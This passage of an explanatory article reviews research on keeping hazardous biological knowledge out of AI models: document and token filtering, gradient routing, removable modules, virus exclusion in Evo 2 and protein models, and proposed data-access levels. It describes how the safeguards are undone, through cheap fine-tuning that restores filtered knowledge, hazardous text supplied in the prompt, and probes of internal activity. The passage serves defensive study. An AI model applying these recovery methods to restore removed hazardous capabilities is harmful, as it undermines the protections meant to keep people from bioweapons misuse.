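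This is a calculation rather than an experimental result, but the arithmetic is correct. At the speed O'Brien and colleagues measured during pretraining, one chip would take just under nine hours to process 305 million tokens. The weaker assumption is that the filtered model has fully caught up by the end of the run. *Deep Ignorance* presents 10,000 steps as an amount of fine-tuning that its models resisted, while Maiwald and colleagues treat it as enough to recover what was lost. If the model had not fully caught up, the price would be higher, but ten times as much fine-tuning would still cost only about $500.

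The two papers agree more than they seem to. Filtering is highly resistant compared with safeguards that fail after a few dozen or a few hundred steps. But reversing it takes little training compared with what a determined attacker could do, or with training a model from scratch, since 305 million tokens is less than 0.06% of each model's pretraining data. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run 100 steps of fine-tuning can almost certainly run thousands.

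The researchers expect the harder part to be getting the right text. WMDP's papers and questions cost more than $200,000 to assemble, and they think an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars and find expert help. That seems to overstate the difficulty of collecting published knowledge, because the papers came from PubMed, a public index of biomedical research, and the $200,000 also paid for the test questions. Hazardous material that is hard to find could be much more difficult to collect. Nobody knows how good an attacker's collection would have to be. Maiwald and colleagues also assume that a suitable dataset exists, and they note that some people lack the skill to fine-tune a language model.

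Once one capable person shares an altered copy, others can misuse it without the skill to alter the model themselves. Filtering an open-weight model therefore works best for stopping casual misuse and accidental leaks, and for gaining some time.

More recent work suggests that filtered knowledge can be made harder to restore. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered a training set and repeatedly pushed the model away from the unwanted subject during pretraining. At one billion parameters, their model needed over 20 times as much fine-tuning text as one that was only filtered to match an unfiltered model on medical papers. If the same factor applied to the Deep Ignorance models, which nobody has shown, the $50 fine-tuning job would cost about $1,000.

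### Hazardous text in the prompt

A filtered model lacks certain facts but can still use them when they appear in its prompt. To test how well, O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 difficult questions from the summaries of biology papers. The filtered models did well when given the relevant summary with the question. A person who attaches a paper to the request, or connects the model to a search engine, can therefore supply much of what the filter removed.

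Circuit breaking helped against supplied text because it interferes with how the model processes hazardous text, whatever its source. Filtered models with this added defence mostly failed the questions even when the supplied text contained the answer. But none of the tested defences, alone or together, withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied text.

O'Brien and colleagues argue that a model with a search tool offers limited uplift in such cases, since the person could have run the search without it. This is true of finding a paper but less so of understanding it. Zhang's novices did much better with models than with the internet alone, but it is hard to tell how much of this came from the models' stored knowledge and how much from their ability to explain and apply what they read. If it came mostly from that ability, filtering would reduce uplift much less than its effect on the proxy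 test suggests.

The developer of a closed model can turn the same weakness into an advantage by filtering hazardous material out of the training data and keeping it in a separate database, which the model could search only for trusted users such as vetted scientists. Developers can't restrict access this way with open weights, since anyone can attach any database to the model.

### Anthropic's study

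Anthropic published a similar experiment on 19 August 2025 that covered chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons as well as biological ones. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) compared several ways to detect hazardous documents, from matching a list of names to prompting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to judge them. They then pretrained pairs of models from scratch, one model in each pair on filtered data and the other on the same number of unfiltered documents.

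Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the most accurate filter on a set of artificial test documents, but scanning all the training data with it would have cost too much. Chen and colleagues instead used a much smaller fine-tuned model that was almost as accurate. When they added Claude as a second check on the small model's choices, the model trained on the filtered data scored slightly higher on hazardous questions. They suspect this happened because real training documents differ from the artificial ones. A developer therefore can't show that its filter works by reporting only the filter's accuracy.

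With the chosen filter, accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the filter removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing (2.9 of 8.7 points). At that setting, Chen and colleagues found no significant loss of performance in prose, code, mathematics, general knowledge, or ordinary chemistry and biology. Stricter settings reduced performance in chemistry and biology first.

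The result supports the claim that a developer can filter training data without much damage to the model's other abilities. It is weaker evidence that filtering makes a model safe, since the unfiltered model scored only slightly above chance and two-thirds of that small advantage remained after filtering. Chen and colleagues left the effect of fine-tuning for future work.

### Which developers say they filter

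O'Brien and colleagues cite public statements by Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic about filtering harmful content. In these statements, none of the companies explains precisely what it removed, how much it removed or how it checked the result. Maiwald and colleagues name Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma 3 among the released models trained on filtered data.

OpenAI has said a little more about gpt-oss, its open-weight model of August 2025. According to Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), OpenAI wrote in the model's documentation that it filtered the pretraining data for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge". Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, who had the original idea for *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune that companies keep such details secret because they want to protect their competitive position and worry about copyright claims.

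Some secrecy about a filter is reasonable, since a full list of removed documents would show an attacker what to read. O'Brien and colleagues withheld theirs for a similar reason. But developers could publish the share of data removed and test scores from before and after filtering without helping anyone misuse the model, and until they do, outsiders cannot tell how thorough a filter is.

### What biology loses

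Even the weak version of the filter discarded documents it should have kept. O'Brien and colleagues' sample of the material it removed includes a review of infections in Crohn's disease, a study of hepatitis B patients, an encyclopedia article on combining antibiotics, a news story about oil prices during the COVID-19 pandemic and a page about a cancelled basketball tournament. The team acknowledges that its filters probably made many such mistakes and expects better classifiers to make fewer.

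The benchmarks probably understate how much biologists lose from the filtering. For its main comparisons, the team left virology and medical genetics out of the general-knowledge scores because those subjects overlap with the hazardous material. That makes sense for testing whether the filter damaged unrelated knowledge, but a virologist working on vaccines needs the same knowledge the filter was meant to remove. Multiple-choice questions also cannot show whether the model has become a worse research assistant.

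More accurate filters would keep the basketball page in the training data but might not keep the virology. Anthropic warns that some dual-use abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate them cleanly. For closed models, *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) suggests making one filtered model and one complete model, the pair that Sandbrink's plan seems to need. The developer could make the complete version by training the filtered one on the removed material instead of starting from scratch.

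### From 6.9 billion parameters to the frontier

The Deep Ignorance models were small and weak even by the standards of 2025. They handled only text, had not been trained as chatbots and had less knowledge of the proxy subjects than other open models of similar size. A frontier model is trained on far more data, can reason through a problem over many steps and can search for information it lacks.

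There is some evidence that filtering remains effective as models get larger. Maiwald and colleagues cite two studies of language models, with up to 1.8 billion and 5 billion parameters, in which filtering lowered performance on the removed subject more in larger models, because they would otherwise have learned more of it. But these models are far below the frontier, and the studies do not show whether a model that reasons well could work out missing steps from the ordinary biology it learned.

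Filter errors may also matter more at larger scale. A filter that misses 2% of hazardous documents leaves more of them in a larger collection, and a more capable model may learn more from each. Developers could set a stricter threshold, but this would also remove more harmless biology text.

For a closed frontier model, filtering can be one layer of protection among several. Someone who got past the classifier would reach a model with less hazardous knowledge, and the developer could still control its search tools. With open weights, the developer can't enforce a classifier or control search tools, so safety depends much more on the filtering. In *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, O'Brien worries that companies treat filtering as a robust solution for open-weight models. He expects aggressive filtering to work only for a time, and wants developers to invest in methods that stop a model both from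 learning hazardous knowledge and from reasoning about it when someone supplies the text.

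## Removing less: filtering single tokens and storing hazardous knowledge apart

A filter that works on whole documents has to keep or discard each one in full. If a long review of vaccine production has one paragraph on growing a dangerous virus, the filter must either remove the whole review, including the useful material, or leave that paragraph in the training data for the model to learn from.

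*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* shows how common such mixed documents are in educational web text, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a hazardous subject. A document classifier marked 18% of the documents as medical, but only about half of the tokens in those documents were medical. Only about 23% of all documents had no medical tokens. A document filter would therefore remove a lot of ordinary text and still leave many medical passages in place.

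Those leftovers matter because models can learn from short passages. Alec Radford, who co-wrote the paper, saw this in 2019 with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. It learned some basic French from occasional French passages in its English training documents.

### Masking tokens in the training loss

During pretraining, a language model predicts each token of a text from the tokens before it, and the training loss measures how badly it did. For a text of *T* tokens, the loss is

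*L* = −Σ log *p*(*x*ₜ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ₋₁),

where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and the sum runs over all *T* tokens. Training adjusts the weights to make *L* smaller.

Token filtering gives each token a label *m*ₜ, which is 0 if a classifier flags the token as part of the unwanted subject and 1 if it does not. The loss becomes

*L*′ = −Σ *m*ₜ log *p*(*x*ₜ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ₋₁).

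A flagged token adds nothing to this sum, so training does not push the model to predict it better.

Suppose a classifier flags "ibuprofen" in the sentence "She took ibuprofen and went home", where each word counts as one token. If the model gave that word a probability of 1% and each of the other five words 25%, the ordinary loss (with natural logarithms) is 4.6 + 6.9 = 11.5. The masked loss leaves out the 4.6 for "ibuprofen", so it is 6.9. Ordinary training would adjust the model most to predict "ibuprofen", the word it predicted worst, while masked training adjusts it only to predict the other five.

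Rathi and Radford tried two versions of token filtering. Loss masking leaves the sentence intact, so "ibuprofen" still helps the model predict the words that follow, and the model may learn a little about how people use it. Removal replaces the word with a neutral placeholder, so the model learns nothing from it, but the text has a gap.

The classifier has to label each token using the surrounding text, because "virus" can be a medical term in one article and a computer security term in another. The final classifier had 224 million parameters, used the text on both sides of each token, and differed from the reference labels about 11% of the time. Running it took a small fraction of the computing needed for pretraining.

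### Results up to 1.8 billion parameters

Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They wanted to lower performance in medicine (the forget domain) while preserving it everywhere else (the retain domain). Biology was the hardest part of the retain domain to preserve because it is so close to medicine. At 521 million parameters, they varied how strict the filters were, removing 3% to 50% of all tokens. For the same loss of medical ability, token filtering reduced biology performance less than document filtering did.

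Both kinds of filtering became more effective as the models grew. At 1.8 billion parameters, the model trained with token removal was so poor at predicting medical text that an unfiltered model could match it with about 1/7,000 of the computing, compared with about 1/30 for document filtering. The 1/7,000 figure is probably imprecise because it seems to require extrapolating below the smallest model in the series. Computing needs grow roughly with the square of model size, so that model used around 1/900 as much as the largest. The gap between the two methods is still large enough that a considerable error would not change which one was more effective.

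The largest models trained on filtered data scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Token filtering lowered scores only slightly in biology and not at all in other subjects. These scores are better evidence than the loss alone, because loss masking directly changes the training objective.

Token filtering also improved tamper resistance. Fine-tuning the 1.8-billion-parameter model on medical text until it matched an unfiltered one took 13 times as much text after token removal as after RMU, an unlearning method. It took three times as much as after RMU when the model had been trained with loss masking, and 1.5 times as much with document filtering. O'Brien and colleagues reported a far larger advantage for document filtering, though with a different subject, filter and set of comparison methods.

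Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed less fine-tuning, relative to their pretraining, to recover filtered knowledge, which may mean that filtering protects frontier models less. Maiwald and colleagues found the opposite trend in protein models. The two results may be compatible, because Maiwald and colleagues gave every model the same amount of pretraining data, while Rathi and Radford gave larger models more. The absolute amount of fine-tuning needed for recovery could rise with model size in both cases.

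A model without medical knowledge can still recognise medical questions well enough to refuse them. After the same refusal training, models trained with token removal refused medical questions twice as often as unfiltered models, without refusing many more ordinary requests. Models trained with document filtering did worse, refusing ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford suspect that the token-filtered models learned to separate familiar words from unfamiliar ones, which would be a fairly crude skill. These models were worse than unfiltered ones at telling neurology from infectious disease, so a developer could not easily train them to refuse one and discuss the other.

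### What labelling errors do

When Rathi and Radford flipped some of the classifier's labels, the first few errors did the most harm and later ones did progressively less. A weak classifier can still make an effective filter if the developer lowers its threshold and discards more tokens. The stricter filters reduced performance in every subject, but large models can partly make up for that because enough harmless text remains for them to learn from.

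Token classifiers tolerated noisy labels better than document classifiers did. When trained on labels from a much smaller model, a token classifier became more accurate than that model, while a document classifier became less accurate. This could be useful in biosecurity, where expert labels are expensive.

Starting the filter 40% of the way through pretraining made it about ten times less effective, so a developer who discovers a hazard late gains little by filtering the remaining data.

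Even with perfect labels, filtering may not remove the ability the developer wants to remove, because the classifier detects knowledge about a subject. Some text may help a model with hazardous tasks without mentioning that subject.

### Steering knowledge into weights that can be deleted

A second approach leaves the hazardous text in the training data but confines most of what the model learns from it to a marked group of weights, which the developer can delete later. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced the general method. Normal training calculates a gradient, which indicates how each weight should change to lower the loss. Gradient routing blocks some of these changes, depending on which text the model is learning from.

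In one experiment with harmless text, Cloud and colleagues trained a model so that predictions of the word "California" could affect only one chosen slot in its internal activity. Afterwards, the words most closely tied to that slot included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", although the researchers had not assigned them to it. They call this effect absorption. It suggests that if a developer labelled only part of the hazardous text, the model could still store much of what it learned from the rest in the same place.

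The version in *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) is easiest to understand using a model with just two blocks of weights, block A for general knowledge and block B for hazardous knowledge.

| Training text | Blocks in use for the prediction | Blocks that change |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled hazardous | A and B | B only |
| Labelled harmless | A only | A only |
| Unlabelled | A and B | A and B |

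After training, the developer sets every weight in B to zero. Block A should still work on its own, since it was trained on harmless text with B switched off.

Suppose each block is a single number, and the model's knowledge of some hazardous fact is their sum, with 10 as full mastery. Training on labelled text raises B from 0 to 9 and leaves A at 0. The model then trains on an unlabelled page that the classifier missed, which changes both blocks equally. Only one point remains to be learned, so each block rises by 0.5. Deleting B leaves the model with 0.5 out of 10. A filtered model has no block B, so enough missed pages could raise its only block to 10.

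Real networks are much messier, but Shilov and colleagues measured a similar effect. They trained a model of 64 million parameters on children's stories in English and Spanish and tried to remove the Spanish. When the labels missed 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, the model left after removal had learned only as much from the missed text as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens of Spanish. That is a leak of less than 1%, and the leak shrank as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

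### Removing biology from a Wikipedia model

Shilov and colleagues then trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia and removed biology, which made up 3.7% of the text. They compared their method with a weak filter that dropped biology articles and a strict one that also dropped articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment.

Each loss of ability is measured as a computing penalty. A penalty of 99% means an ordinary model could do equally well with 1% of the training. In biology, the penalty was 99% for gradient masking and 95% and 96% for the two filters. In medicine, chemistry and the environment, it was 38% for gradient masking, 7% for the weak filter and 67% for the strict one. Gradient masking therefore removed slightly more biology than the strict filter and kept much more of the neighbouring subjects.

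The penalty on general knowledge was 5% to 6%, which would be expensive on a frontier model. The filtered models instead improved on general topics, because the computing freed by filtering was used to train them on more general text.

Fine-tuning took 350 steps to restore the biology knowledge, the same as after strict filtering, compared with 50 after RMU. The method therefore shares the strengths and limits of filtering. Shilov and colleagues expect hazardous text in a prompt to get around it too.

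### Several modules in one model

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) gave each hazardous subject its own small module beside a shared core. Their main models had 800 million parameters and modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. Training on virology text always updated the virology module and, half of the time, the core too. Letting the core learn more from such text makes the full model better at the subject but leaves more knowledge of it in the core when the developer removes the module.

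When every text was labelled, the method came close to separate filtered models in both what it kept and what it removed. Training five filtered models, one without any of the four subjects and four with one subject each, takes five times the computing of a single run. The modular model needed only one run, and the modules in use made the layers that hold them at most 10% larger. Each of the four modules can be on or off, which allows 16 combinations, and performance held up when all four were on.

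The modules helped most when labels were missing. With only half of the data labelled, the model with modules performed as well on the removed subjects as an ordinary model 60% of the way through training, compared with 85% for filtering. The 60% figure is still high, but some of it reflects general language skill, which helps a model predict any text, so it does not mean that the model kept 60% of its knowledge of virology.

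A simpler alternative trains the core without the hazardous subjects, then adds a small detachable set of weights, called an adapter, for each subject. Adapters used no more computing than the modules and performed similarly when the labels were complete. They did worse than modules when several were switched on at once, and no better than filtering when half the labels were missing. A developer that wants only two versions and trusts its labels might reasonably prefer adapters.

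### A general version and a full version

With either method, a single training run could produce both models that Sandbrink's plan seems to need, one for the public with the hazardous parts switched off and one for vetted users with them left on. Selective releases, such as that of Claude Mythos Preview, limit who can use a model, but these methods would also change what the public version contains. If virology and cybersecurity were stored in separate modules, a vaccine laboratory could be given access to the first without the second, and a security company to the second without the first.

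Vetting people for access to the full version is only worthwhile if that version performs well enough. In Shilov and colleagues' main set-up it did not. The masking had also slowed learning, so the model had an 85% computing penalty in biology even before deletion. A looser set-up reduced this to 30%, and deletion still raised it to 88%. Roland and colleagues came much closer to ordinary performance with the modules on.

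The developer still has to guard the complete set of weights, because a thief who copied it would get every module. Before an open-weight release, the developer would have to delete the hazardous modules, since anyone who downloaded them could switch them on. The public version would then offer about as much protection as a filtered model, while the developer kept the full version for vetted users of its own service.

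### Untested at the frontier

Roland and colleagues trained models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and the modules gave results close to those of filtering over most of that range. However, they trained only one model of each kind at 2 billion parameters and above, and the largest modular model did suspiciously well on the virology it was meant to keep. They attribute this to its training settings and added their own guess at the correct value to the graph. They also tested tamper resistance only mildly, using about half a million tokens of fine-tuning text per subject, compared with some 300 million in the Deep Ignorance experiment.

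Roland and colleagues warn that the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant could strengthen the separation or weaken it, and nobody knows which it would do. Roland's and Shilov's teams both relied on prediction loss, which may miss abilities that matter in practice. The models Shilov's team trained were also too small for meaningful scores on WMDP, the test used in *Deep Ignorance*.

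Rathi and Radford raise the possibility that filtering becomes more effective as models grow, but only up to a point, after which a very capable model could learn a hazardous skill from the few examples the filter misses. They still expect filtering to help in that case, at least for closed models. A model that lacks the knowledge would have to work through the problem at length in its chain of thought, which would give the developer's classifiers much more text in which to detect the hazardous reasoning.

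## Leaving viruses out of biological models: ESM3, Evo 2 and the protein model study of 2026

Text filters are imprecise because a classifier has to guess what each document or token is about. Biological sequences are easier to sort because public databases record which organism each gene or protein came from, so a developer can mostly exclude viruses by label. Specialised biological models are also small enough for researchers to train the same model with and without the removed data, which makes them a good test of what filtering achieves.

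A viral label is only a rough guide to danger. Many viruses infect only bacteria, and vaccine designers need data about dangerous human viruses. Some proteins from other organisms closely resemble viral ones, so a filter that relies only on the label leaves related material in the training data.

### What a protein or genome model learns

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters, one for each of 20 kinds. ESM-2, a widely used family of protein models, learns by predicting hidden letters in these strings. Evo 2, a genome model, learns by predicting each letter of DNA, which has four kinds, from the letters before it. Neither needs training data that explains what a protein does. Letters that are essential to a protein's function tend to stay the same across related species, so a model that predicts them well has learned something about which changes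 a protein can tolerate.

Researchers often measure such predictions with perplexity, which is roughly the number of letters a model is choosing between at each position. For DNA, random guessing gives a perplexity of 4 and perfect prediction gives 1.

A second kind of test concerns mutations. Laboratories have measured how well thousands of altered versions of a protein still work, and researchers check whether the model ranks those versions in the same order. If *d* is the difference between a version's two ranks and *n* is the number of versions, the rank correlation (with no ties) is

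*ρ* = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)).

Suppose the laboratory ranks five versions 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and the model ranks them 2, 1, 3, 5, 4. The squared differences add up to 4, so *ρ* is 1 − 24/120, or 0.8. A model with no relevant knowledge would score around 0.

### What ESM3-open and Evo 2 left out

ESM3-open is a small open-weight model that can design proteins. According to the *Model Card for esm3-sm-open-v1*, EvolutionaryScale trained the model on 2.78 billion natural proteins after removing virus-related data and some proteins from organisms on the US government's list of dangerous pathogens and toxins. The company also filtered potentially harmful keywords from the part of the model that describes what a protein does. Maiwald and colleagues summarise the developers' finding that ESM3-open became substantially worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins but lost little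 performance on other proteins.

*Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026) describes a much broader model, trained on 9 trillion letters of DNA. Its developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, organisms whose cells have a nucleus, such as animals, plants and fungi. They kept bacteriophages, the viruses that infect bacteria. The exclusion covers viruses of crops and livestock as well as those that infect humans.

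Evo 2's developers reported that it predicted the DNA of the excluded viruses less well than that of bacteriophages, and ranked mutations in human viruses poorly. Prompts for the excluded viruses produced only random DNA, according to BioNews' *Evo 2 marks first year as the largest fully open biological AI model*.

These results concern the models as released. Both have open weights, so anyone can train them further.

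### What remained or returned in Evo 2

*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) introduces BioRiskEval, a set of tests for measuring how much of the excluded ability someone could get back. The tests measure how well a model predicts the genomes of human viruses, ranks mutations in their proteins, and predicts virulence. The virulence test uses records of how lethal strains of influenza A were to mice.

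Fine-tuning Evo 2 on relatives of a virus species, but not the species itself, improved its predictions for that species. Within an hour on one advanced chip, the model's perplexity on that species fell to the level of its perplexity on the harmless DNA in its original training data. Predictions improved much less for more distant relatives. In one virus family, fine-tuning lowered perplexity on a left-out genus (a group of related species) by about 20%, and in another it made no significant difference.

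On the mutation tests, fine-tuning raised the average correlation from 0.034 to 0.164. It took about 29 hours on one chip, which would cost around $115 at $4 an hour. But Wei and colleagues reached almost the same score, 0.159, without changing Evo 2, by fitting a simple formula to the model's internal activity. They concluded that the model already contained some of the relevant knowledge but did not reveal it in its ordinary output.

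The same approach gave a correlation of 0.46 for virulence, where 1 would be perfect. The correlation for a general language model that had not trained on DNA sequences works out at about 0.26. More than half of the apparent knowledge of virulence may therefore come from simple patterns in the data that almost any model could capture, such as similar strains having similar effects.

To judge whether the filtered ability had fully returned, Wei and colleagues needed to know how well Evo 2 would have done without the filter. No such model existed, so they used ESM-2, which had trained on viral proteins. The two models differ in much more than the filter, since ESM-2 reads proteins instead of DNA and learns differently. ESM-2 is also relatively weak on viral proteins for a protein model, so it is easy to match.

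Evo 2 scored 0.164 on the mutation tests after fine-tuning, but the BioRiskEval results do not show how much of the ability removed by filtering this recovered. If an unfiltered model would have scored 0.40, the filter removed most of the ability and fine-tuning restored only part of it. If an unfiltered model would have scored 0.17, the recovery was almost complete.

Wei, Siegel and Henderson add in *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* that a correlation of around 0.2 is far too low for reliable malicious use. That is reassuring about Evo 2, but the correlation may be low partly because biological models are still poor at this task in general, which could change.

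In a separate study of Evo 2, *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned one copy of the model on viruses that infect humans and another on bacteriophages, to distinguish the effect of the hazardous data from that of extra training in general. On human viruses that neither copy had seen, median perplexity was 3.83 for the original model, 3.73 for the bacteriophage copy and 3.55 for the copy trained on human viruses. All three are close to the 4 that random guessing would give. With only 12 test viruses, the difference between the two fine-tuned copies was not statistically significant.

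The copy trained on human viruses also became slightly better at identifying mutations that help the COVID-19 virus escape antibodies, although its training had included no COVID-19 sequences. Given one mutation that does this and one that doesn't, it would rank them correctly about 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and about 80% for an existing specialised tool. For this task, the filter on Evo 2 therefore keeps little from a misuser that they couldn't get elsewhere, although a general model could help with many tasks that have no specialised tool. Black and colleagues had to shorten the stretch of DNA that the model reads at once, which may have weakened it, and they did not test its ability to generate sequences.

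GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* cites both studies as evidence that filtering slows or deters misusers without blocking them. That seems a fair reading, but without an unfiltered Evo 2 to compare against, neither study could measure how much capability the filter had removed.

### The same protein model with and without viruses

Maiwald and colleagues, a team that included researchers at UK AISI, trained the missing twins. They used the ESM-2 design at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, and trained every model from scratch for the same number of steps on about 315 billion tokens. One version at each size saw all the data. The filtered versions left out sets of proteins that fit inside one another:

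- proteins from viruses that infect humans;
- proteins from viruses that infect any eukaryote;
- proteins from all viruses;
- proteins from all viruses, together with their close relatives in other organisms.

The narrowest filter removed 0.11% of the database entries, and the broadest removed 4.8%. At 3 billion parameters, the team trained only an unfiltered model and models with the two broadest filters.

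The researchers then tested the models in three ways, on both viral and other proteins. They had the models predict hidden letters and rank mutations, and they checked whether the models' internal activity revealed which distant parts of a protein chain touch when it folds. The last test matters because it examines the models' internals rather than their output, and Wei and colleagues had found remaining knowledge in the internals of Evo 2.

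Filtering worsened predictions of hidden amino acids in viral proteins at every model size, while perplexity on other proteins changed by less than 1%. In the mutation tests, the effect was statistically significant only in the two largest models. At 3 billion parameters, removing all viral proteins lowered the average rank correlation by 0.124 across 31 viral tests and left the average across 186 non-viral tests unchanged. In the folding test, accuracy fell by 2.8 percentage points on viral proteins and rose by 0.6 points on others, so filtering also had a small effect on the model's internal activity.

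The effect varied widely between virus families. Most of the fall came from the six tests on retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, where the correlation dropped by 0.342. This was the only family for which Maiwald and colleagues could be confident of any fall. The average fall on the other 25 tests was about 0.07, and on the nine tests for the influenza family it was only 0.018.

Filtering probably reduced performance most on retroviruses because the unfiltered model was best at them. It could not reduce performance much on viruses the unfiltered model had learned little about. An average across viruses can therefore make a filter look protective against viruses in general when it has hardly changed the model's performance on influenza, one of the more obvious pandemic threats.

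The effect of filtering grew with model size. Between 8 million and 3 billion parameters, the correlation on viral mutations rose by 0.196 for the unfiltered model and by 0.071 for the model trained without viral proteins. The filtered model thus gained 36% as much from scale as the unfiltered model on viral proteins, compared with 99% on other proteins. The 95% confidence interval for the 36% figure is wide, from 13% to 60%, but the difference between viral and other proteins is clear. If the pattern continued, filtering would have a larger effect as protein models improved.

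At 650 million parameters, the broadest filter removed 42 times as many entries as the narrowest, but the resulting increase in loss on viral proteins was only 1.6 times as large. The broad filter's advantage was greater in larger models. Removing only some virus families worsened performance mainly on those families. A developer could therefore weaken a model on particular families without losing much performance elsewhere, but could not expect removing one family to weaken the model on another.

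### Full recovery for less than $80

Maiwald and colleagues next fine-tuned the filtered models on the proteins they had removed. They counted an ability as recovered once the model matched its unfiltered version, a standard that nobody could apply to Evo 2. The most expensive ability to recover was predicting hidden letters at 3 billion parameters, which took 12 to 20 hours on one advanced chip and cost $47 to $79. Recovering the ability to rank mutations cost roughly a third as much. Recovery needed less than 0.5% as much training data as the original pretraining.

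The recovered models still scored somewhat below the unfiltered model on a few individual mutation tests, and they became slightly worse on non-viral proteins. Neither would hinder a misuser much. Recovery cost more for larger models, and Maiwald and colleagues think the cost could become substantial for much larger ones. It is currently low enough that filtering mainly stops people who lack the skill or interest to retrain a model.

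The protein model study of 2026 concludes that filtering can selectively suppress an ability in protein models but is not a robust safeguard by itself. The low cost of restoring the ability depends on having the removed data. The study's estimate excludes the cost of finding and preparing that data because most viral protein sequences are already public. If the data were hard to obtain, the cost of computing would matter much less, since the models mostly failed to learn about a virus family without examples from it. BioRiskEval similarly found that learning transferred easily between closely related species but weakly between genera.

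The protection would probably be incomplete even then. Further training on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins, which the filter allowed, restored some of the filtered model's lost ability to rank viral mutations. The unfiltered model gained more from the same training, so a gap remained.

The study's team trained each version only once, which makes differences between sizes less certain, and used only one model design, which is weak on viruses. The team also trained the models for less time than the original ESM-2, and the effect of filtering was still growing when training stopped, so the study may understate that effect. Filtering might have less effect on some newer protein models because they look up related sequences when they make a prediction, much as a filtered language model can use a paper that someone attaches. All the tests measure knowledge of viral proteins, and nobody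 has established how a change in these scores relates to the risk of an attack.

### Biosecurity data levels

If filtering fails because the removed data is easy to get, governments could restrict the data. More than 100 researchers endorsed this idea at a meeting for the 50th anniversary of the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed on precautions for genetic engineering. In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) developed the idea into five biosecurity data levels (BDLs), which classify data by what an AI model could learn from it.

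| Level | What falls in it | Who gets access |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | The vast majority of biological data | Anyone |
| BDL-1 | Sequences and protein structures of viruses that infect eukaryotes | Users of a managed service that records and limits downloads |
| BDL-2 | Data on traits such as host range, for virus families that could cause pandemics in animals | Users with an accredited identity |
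| BDL-3 | Data on traits such as transmissibility and immune evasion, for virus families likely to infect humans | Users with approval for a particular use, in a secure computing environment |
| BDL-4 | Data on variants more transmissible, virulent or evasive than known natural ones, for families likely to cause human pandemics | As for BDL-3, with screening beforehand |

At the top two levels, scientists would send their code to a secure environment that holds the data instead of downloading the data. Staff would check the results before releasing them, and the rules would bar anyone from taking out the raw weights of a model trained on the most hazardous data. Health researchers already work this way with patient records in England and the United States, though not for training large AI models.

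An independent Pathogen Data Board would write the rules, which would apply to all scientists, not only those with government grants. Bloomfield and colleagues also want guaranteed deadlines for decisions and a right of appeal. They argue that data controls could make publishing model weights safer, because someone who downloaded a filtered model would lack the data to restore what was missing.

Most of that benefit would come in the future, because the proposal covers only newly created data. The viral sequences that researchers used to restore abilities in Evo 2 and the protein models already existed, so the levels would not have prevented any of those results. Withdrawing every public copy would hardly be feasible.

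The case for the levels therefore depends on whether more dangerous models will need data that laboratories have not yet produced. Bloomfield and colleagues think they will. They believe that sequences alone reveal too little about how a virus behaves in a living body, and that models would need laboratory measurements of traits such as transmissibility. *Importance of Data in AI-Enabled Biological Models* (2026), a summary of a US National Academies report, lends some support to this view, saying that well-curated biological data is scarce outside a few areas such as protein sequences and structures. But some models already use sequences alone to predict how well viruses function, and Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme would need revision if models learned to generalise far enough from such data.

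The levels are also much harder to apply than the filters used in the experiments. A database can show that a sequence came from a virus, but someone has to judge whether a new experiment would teach a model about immune evasion. Lawfare, which interviewed two of the proposal's authors, lists this among the difficulties. Bloomfield and colleagues criticise existing American rules because scientists must judge what is "reasonably anticipated" to make a pathogen more infectious, yet they define their own levels with the same phrase. They expect the board to replace it with objective criteria, such as lists of virus families and types of data. Until such lists exist, it is hard to estimate how much research the rules would cover.

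### What the levels would cost vaccine and virus research

Filtering an open-weight model's training data hinders virologists little and offers little protection, because fine-tuning can restore the missing ability. A vaccine researcher can fine-tune a protein model for a particular virus for less than $80. Controls on data would be harder to get around, so they would stop more misusers but also burden scientists more. Black and colleagues warn that limiting models' abilities with viruses could hold back vaccine design, especially in an epidemic, when speed is most important.

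The US National Institutes of Health uses committees to screen requests for human genetic data, and experience with that system suggests where delays might arise. Bloomfield and colleagues report that a decision can take months, that scientists have complained of arbitrary refusals, and that appeals are difficult or impossible. The deadlines and appeals they propose are meant to avoid these problems, but someone would have to pay for enough qualified reviewers. Secure environments with enough computing power to train AI models are also expensive. Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to fund a shared platform so that small laboratories can comply. User fees would support its later operation.

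Advocates of open science object more broadly that free access to data speeds up discovery and lets other scientists check results. Under the higher levels, a researcher who doubted a published finding might need approval to examine the measurements behind it. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (2026), a related article in *Science* by the team behind the proposal, also says that unrestricted access has generally served science and society well. It recommends restrictions only for a narrow set of pathogen data, with regular reassessment.

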